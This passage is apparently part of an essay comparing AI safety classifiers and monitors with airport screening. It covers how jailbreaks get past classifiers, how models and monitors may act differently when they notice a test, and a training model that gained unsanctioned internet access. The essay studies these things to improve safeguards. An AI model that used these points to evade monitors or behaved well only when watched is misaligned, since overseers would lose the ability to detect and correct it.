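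The guarantee is valid, but it does not yet amount to security. An attacker doesn't have to stay within the distance *R*, and could try to fool a camera with a sticker or a different object altogether. The guarantee also ensures only that the answer stays the same, so if the classifier wrongly calls the original input harmless, it will make the same mistake for every input within that distance.

For text, it is hard to define "nearby" in a way that matters. A developer might prove that replacing any three words of a request leaves a classifier's decision unchanged, but an attacker could still rewrite the whole request, translate it or spread it over a long conversation. Harmful answers should never appear, whatever the input, so a useful guarantee would have to cover nearly everything a person could type. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences with such guarantees while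 researchers cannot define either the harm or the limits of the attack.

### The case for imperfect classifiers

Developers mostly accept that determined experts can break their classifiers. They argue that a classifier can still prevent harm if it makes attacks slow and expensive and gives the company time to notice them.

The argument is strongest for people who need a lot of help. In a safeguards plan from May 2025, Anthropic expected that the people it was most worried about would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company therefore runs more powerful classifiers on past conversations to look for jailbreaks that the first classifiers missed. Suppose this later check had only a 5% chance of detecting each harmful exchange. Over 60 exchanges, it would have a 95% chance of detecting at least one, and Anthropic could then close the account and retrain the classifier.

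This works less well if a jailbreak that gets past the later classifier once will get past it every time. The company must also act before the attacker has learned enough, because it cannot take back an answer it has already given.

Even a successful jailbreak may be less useful to the attacker than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions under two of the attacks that had worked against the earlier classifiers. It fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. A novice would have trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones. But the researchers expect that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

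Delay can also be useful by itself. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that AI can do something dangerous and malicious people being able to use that ability cheaply. Governments can use that time to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers can easily find its flaws. The buffer is temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, and sooner or later someone will release one without good safeguards.

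A classifier hinders the first person to find a jailbreak more than it hinders those who reuse it. Finding the first universal jailbreak takes an expert seven hours. If the expert publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it, so the speed of the repair matters as much as the difficulty of the original attack. Attackers can also switch to another model. In July 2026, someone who could not get past Fable 5 could have broken one of two other leading models for less than $300, which Anthropic's classifiers could not have prevented.

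## Which lessons from airport screening apply to AI safety classifiers?

Writers on AI safety have borrowed from aviation before, but mainly from the engineering of aircraft. In *AI-DAL*, Cox (2024) proposed levels for the security of AI systems, adapted from the assurance levels that regulators use for aircraft software. The aircraft levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft, and the checks get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. Cox did not cover airport security. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI cited aviation and nuclear power as examples of rigour and conceded that AI developers would find it hard to match them.

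Neither compares safety classifiers with airport scanners, so the six lessons below are inferences from the airport evidence. Nobody has tested them together.

### Tie a result to an exact version

ECAC's results apply only to the listed configuration, including the tray. An equivalent record for a classifier would list its version, its thresholds, any rule for combining scores and the model it guards. In Anthropic's January 2026 system, for example, changing the weight on the probe's score would affect which answers get through, even without any retraining.

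The record should include which model the classifier guards, because that determines how much a miss matters. If a company puts the same classifier in front of a more capable model, the miss rate might stay at 1% while the answers that get through become much more useful to an attacker.

Developers already do some of this. Cunningham and colleagues reported red-team results separately for each design, and CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after Anthropic retrained them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. A retrained classifier might meet neither condition. Users usually can't see which version of a classifier is running, whereas an airport can look up its scanner's software on ECAC's list.

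The strongest objection to full retests is that they would take too long. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's latest system. Repeating that effort for weekly classifier updates would take about 90,000 hours a year, the work of about 45 full-time staff. Cox also warned that testing the security of individual AI systems could become too expensive at the scale a regulator would need. Delaying a repair to retest it is also dangerous, because a known jailbreak keeps working until the repair goes live.

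A company could avoid most of this by releasing an urgent repair after a short automatic test on stored attacks and ordinary conversations. It would then report the earlier red-team result as applying only to the old version until people had attacked the new one. ECAC's simulator re-test works similarly and has the same weakness, because stored attacks include only what somebody has already tried.

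### Let results expire

Trace detectors at airports deteriorated after certification. An unchanged classifier doesn't deteriorate, but its past test results become weaker evidence as attack methods improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks, which weakened the evidence from every earlier test that relied on human red teamers.

OpenAI has a partial version of an expiry rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, commits it to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which "the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI also treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools may bring out more. By the same reasoning, if expert red teamers needed seven hours to break a classifier, the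 best attack takes at most seven hours.

The framework as a whole gets a formal review at least once every 12 months, according to Blockport. A red-team result could be out of date before then. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody publishes a new general attack method. The chance that none has appeared is 53% after six months and 28% after a year.

Any expiry date is arbitrary, though, because a result can become worthless the day after the test or stay sound for years. Cox similarly complained that overly specific AI rules become obsolete almost as soon as they are written. Fixed dates could also encourage developers to rerun old prompts just to renew a pass. An expiry condition such as "a new universal jailbreak" avoids the arbitrary date, but somebody has to notice the event and admit that it counts, and the developer has reasons to be slow. An expiry date is still useful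 as a backstop if renewal requires testing against new attacks.

### Report the worst category as well as the average

An explosives detector in the United States has to exceed a threshold in every category of explosive, because an attacker can choose the one it detects worst. This lesson needs the most adapting for AI safety classifiers. UK AISI had broken every system it tested up to October 2025, so each had at least one method of attack against which its protection mostly failed. Worst-case performance therefore does little to distinguish one system from another. The useful difference between systems is how much effort it takes to find such a method.

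The categories also differ in whether an attacker can substitute one for another. Someone who wants to destroy an aircraft can use any explosive that is powerful enough, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon has no use for a jailbreak that yields only hacking advice. An average of the two times in Davies's example, five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, would describe neither. Reporting the easiest successful route to each kind of harm, whatever the language or style of attack, would be more informative.

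The 2026 figures provide some of the information needed. UK AISI and FAR.AI have published times or costs for attacks on particular kinds of content. OpenAI has separate risk tiers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater. But these tiers grade a model's capabilities, so a company could assess every tier carefully without revealing which route past its classifiers took the least time or money.

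The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave a general argument for looking at the worst case even when nobody is attacking. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from the GPT-4 period, he reasoned that if somebody who is trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, the model will not misbehave by chance either.

One argument against publication is that a list of weak categories helps attackers choose which to exploit. Governments keep detection rates secret for this reason. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with the mathematical certificates for image classifiers, because an attacker who can see them learns where successful attacks may and may not lie. They would therefore show the certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A developer could similarly give the detailed figures to government testers and publish only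 whether every category met a minimum.

### Use testers independent of the developer

TSA headquarters staff recorded lower detection rates than airport staff did when both ran the same test scenarios. Similarly, experts from outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in a system that had withstood the programme's participants.

A developer's own test can also be wrong by accident. In the same talk, Carlini described a defence for image classifiers that had appeared at a leading computer security conference. When the developers attacked it with their own code, the classifier's accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

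Governments already supply independent testers, and in September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced the first four organisations to work inside that company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the terms:

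| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Own priorities within the agreed access |
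| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |

None of this work centres on the classifiers that stop the public from misusing a model. The closest is a second project with METR, which would test the monitors that watch OpenAI's own models. The two sides have a preliminary agreement on it.

The assessors' independence also has limits. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on their requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive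 than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary invitation, but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

The best argument against relying on outsiders is that they know less. An employee who has worked on a system for a year may know where it is fragile, while an outsider with six weeks may find nothing, and the developer can then cite the visit as reassurance. The airport evidence partly supports this objection, because the headquarters testers' better training may explain part of the gap. Independent testers seem useful only if they also have skill, access and time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

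Long relationships between assessors and developers can also make the assessors less independent. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, and Mowshowitz thought that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. ECAC can rotate tests among its laboratories, but AI developers have far fewer qualified assessors to rotate among.

### Keep testing after release, without warning the operators

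Some airport officers recognised local tests, in one case because the testers always used the same bag. An AI company could run an unannounced test by sending harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the engineers or the people who review suspicious users. The test would show whether the first classifier blocked the requests, whether a later check detected them, and how long somebody took to close the accounts.

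There is little public evidence that companies do this. OpenAI comes close inside its research systems, where it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of isolation. It also recently worked with METR to stress test its monitors. After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and staff to look for misuse across accounts, but this search doesn't measure how many attackers it misses.

A company whose popular model faces real attacks every day still needs to pay for tests, because its logs show only the attacks that somebody caught. Suppose a later check catches 100 harmful exchanges in a month. The company cannot tell from this whether the check missed ten or ten thousand others. If testers plant 200 similar exchanges and the check catches 20 of them, its detection rate is about 10%, so there were probably around 1,000 real ones, of which it missed about 900. The accuracy of this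 estimate depends on how closely the planted exchanges resemble the real ones.

Keeping tests secret achieves little for a simple classifier, which cannot become more careful when it is being tested. This is a stronger objection to secrecy, but it doesn't apply to the people who investigate the classifier's alarms, and it may not apply to an AI model that does part of their work.

### Send findings to those who can fix them, with a deadline

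In the 2025–26 shoes audit, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, reportedly excluding the TSA's leaders. AI companies can act on a finding more directly, because the company that receives a jailbreak report usually controls the classifier. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier in less than three weeks, keeping the model off the market in the meantime.

OpenAI responded faster still to an incident in its own research systems. On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that would not have shortened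 the time people spent deciding to give the order.

Any OpenAI employee can also propose making an incident public, and if others object, an internal safety group decides. OpenAI seems to have no public deadline for repairs comparable to the TSA's, which allows 60 days to name an owner and plan a fix. The deadlines in OpenAI's framework are for reporting incidents to the authorities.

But a deadline can make repairs worse. The quickest way to close a case is to block the reported jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness, so the person who found the weakness should try variations of the jailbreak before the company closes the case. Haste may also increase false alarms, and Fable 5's replacement classifier did flag more harmless programming requests.

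It can also be hard to decide who needs to know. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's. Telling the competitor could protect its users, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

### Where the comparison fails

An attacker can send a safety classifier thousands of requests, and the usual penalty is a closed account rather than an arrest, so even a tiny miss rate may eventually let one through. A bomber would probably be in custody after the first failed attempt. The same detection rate therefore protects much less against jailbreaks than against bombs, and passing a test based on that rate gives less assurance.

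A working jailbreak can also spread, because anybody can paste a published prompt, whereas each new attack on an aircraft needs its own bomb and attacker. If only 100 out of 10,000 would-be attackers had the skill to find a jailbreak, one careless or malicious expert could supply it to the other 9,900. This too makes passing the test weaker evidence of safety, because testers measure only how hard a jailbreak is to find.

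An explosive's density and effective atomic number limit how far an attacker can change it, and can help engineers predict whether a scanner will detect an untested material. Harmful text has no such properties, so a classifier's success with one wording is weaker evidence that it will catch another. The answer an attacker seeks must still convey useful information in some form, which gives an output classifier something to look for, but this requirement constrains the attacker less than density does.

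In other ways, classifiers are easier to test than scanners. Testers, like attackers, can make many attempts with little effort. Anthropic's red teamers made 198,000 queries against one design, more than any laboratory could match with live explosives. Testers can also use real harmful requests instead of simulants that may not resemble the real thing. Before release, the developer can run a new classifier on ordinary traffic and measure its false alarms directly, whereas a scanner's false alarms depend on what passengers at a particular airport pack.

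The classifier also doesn't need an officer to finish its work, because it can block a request by itself. The 96% miss rate leaked in 2015 was for machines, officers and procedures together, so it would be a mistake to expect classifiers to fall as far short of their test results. If the company deploys exactly the version it tested, there is also no equivalent of a badly maintained scanner. In these respects, passing a pre-release test is better evidence of performance in use than an airport certificate is. The slower part of the system does depend on people, who investigate suspicious accounts, and tests of the classifier alone don't cover their work.

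An AI company's most important advantage over an airport is that it can record every attempt and update its classifier in days or weeks. New technology takes two to seven years to reach airports, and a checkpoint has no record of the threats it missed. Fast updates make users safer, but they make the pre-release test result less important, because the version that passed may soon be replaced. Much of the protection then depends on how quickly the company notices and responds to new attacks. Recording attempts does not help with open-weight models.

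On balance, a pre-release test probably predicts a classifier's performance on its first day better than certification predicts a scanner's performance in a busy terminal. But the test is a less reliable guide to the following year than certification is.

### Models that notice the test

An officer who recognises a covert test pays more attention, so the recorded detection rate is too high. AI models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main reasons testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly shown that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. In OpenAI's framework, even the lowest tier for loss of control includes models that can understand, if prompted, that they are being evaluated.

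This matters little for a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of activations. It can't infer who sent a request or why, and the same activations always produce the same score. A probe can still do better in tests than in use if the test prompts are unlike real ones, but a more representative sample of prompts is the remedy.

A model-based monitor is a language model that reads a conversation, or the record of another model's work, and reasons about whether something is wrong. It might infer from an artificial scenario that it is being tested and then examine the case more strictly. If it had goals of its own, it might also behave well only when it thought somebody was checking. A monitor may notice a test without changing its decision, so testers have to measure separately whether it notices and whether its decisions change. Monitors and classifiers overlap, since a classifier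 can itself be a small language model trained to give a score. The problem applies more to safeguards that reason more about their situation.

The monitored model may also notice that it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the monitor has nothing to catch, so a clean result doesn't show whether the monitor works or how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

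Unlike the TSA, AI testers can give the same monitor the same case twice. Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 harmful records, but only 780 after the testers remove signs of a test, such as an implausible company name. The difference of 12 percentage points is an estimate of how much the monitor's awareness of being tested inflated the first result. The real effect could be larger if the monitor still recognised some of the edited records as tests. OpenAI does something related when it tests a model before employees start using it widely. 日本時事新聞 reports that some of these tests replay records of real programming work at the company, which should look less like a test than an invented scenario does.

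### What rules and commitments require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's framework serves as both the public summary that the code calls for and the company's safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits to assessing these risks before deployment, testing whether its safeguards work, and withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

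An airport detection standard sets numerical limits on misses and false alarms. OpenAI's framework instead defines tiers by dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the company judges whether its safeguards are sufficient for each tier. Two developers could follow the same code and accept very different miss rates.

Less is public about the US arrangements. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes any minimum test of classifiers. The export controls on Fable 5,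 imposed the same month as the order, suggest that the arrangements are not entirely voluntary.

In September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company handles a model from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. Before release, an automated system attacks the model again to check its robustness, and outsiders test the most capable models. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or postpone the release.

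A safety case can include evidence that a pass/fail test leaves out, such as how quickly the company can shut a model down. But the developer chooses which claims to argue for, and, at OpenAI, an internal group and a committee of the Foundation's board check the decision. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's claims and publish the results, an approach it bases partly on auditing in other high-stakes industries.

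OpenAI also says it wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory, and it supports two California bills on outside testing. SB 813 concerns the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. In 1990, two years after the Lockerbie bombing, Congress decided who would certify airport detectors.
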